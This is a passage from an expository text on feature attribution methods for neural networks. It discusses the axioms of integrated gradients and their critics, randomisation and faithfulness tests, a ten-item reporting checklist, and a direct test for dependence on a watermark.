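Treating the axioms as minimum standards only partly answers Bilodeau and colleagues. A method that met minimum standards could still be useful in other ways, but any method that is complete and linear in their sense loses the information about what a small change would do. Those two conditions exclude the gradient, which is the better method for a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help.

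Defenders could reply, using Ancona and colleagues' distinction, that her question is local and the axioms concern global attribution. That is fair, but it means the axioms only govern how to divide a change in output among the features, and people who want an explanation don't always want such a division. Sundararajan and colleagues were therefore too general when they wrote that every attribution method must satisfy Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance.

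Experimental comparisons have not settled which methods are best. Integrated gradients came last in the tests that You and colleagues ran on film reviews, but other tests could rank the methods differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak agreement between popular measures of faithfulness, so the method ranked highest on one measure is often lowest on another. Retraining the network after removing the highest-scoring features avoids unfamiliar damaged inputs, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a new network instead of the one the user wanted to explain.

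Some tests catch failures that the axioms miss. One check replaces a network's weights with random values, after which the explanations should change substantially. The equal-split method would fail because its heat map of a photograph against a black baseline is uniform over the non-black pixels for any network that depends on all of them, trained or random. Guided backpropagation, which violates Sensitivity(a), also fails this check.

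### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study using attributions should report. The table lists each item with their illustrative example, which applies integrated gradients to an image classifier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
| Features | Individual pixels |
| Baseline | A heavily blurred copy of the photograph |
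| How the method represents an absent feature | Its value in the baseline |
| Path or sampling method | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms met and not met | Both sensitivities, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, symmetry |
| Approximation error | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Result of a randomisation check | The explanation changes when the weights are random |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | One figure for each |
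| Known weaknesses in this setting | Unnatural images along the path |

The axioms are one of the ten items on the list. Several of the others would have prevented confusions described earlier, such as comparing scores for a probability with scores for a logit, or publishing a heat map without its baseline. The list also recommends reporting whether the scores were clipped, smoothed or made absolute before display, since absolute values hide the difference between evidence for and against a class.

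When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of absent features, and then measuring their approximation errors. A study should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. By this standard, the (1, 0) and (½, ½) scores for the workshop are a real disagreement, because both methods explain the same output from the same baseline without approximation.

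The axioms don't cover the decision that the scores will inform. Bilodeau and colleagues think users should define that decision first, since a direct test may then be better than any attribution. In their example, a user who suspects that a classifier relies on a 10-pixel watermark can change those pixels slightly at random and watch the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Integrated gradients takes much less computation, but it offers no such guarantee for this question.
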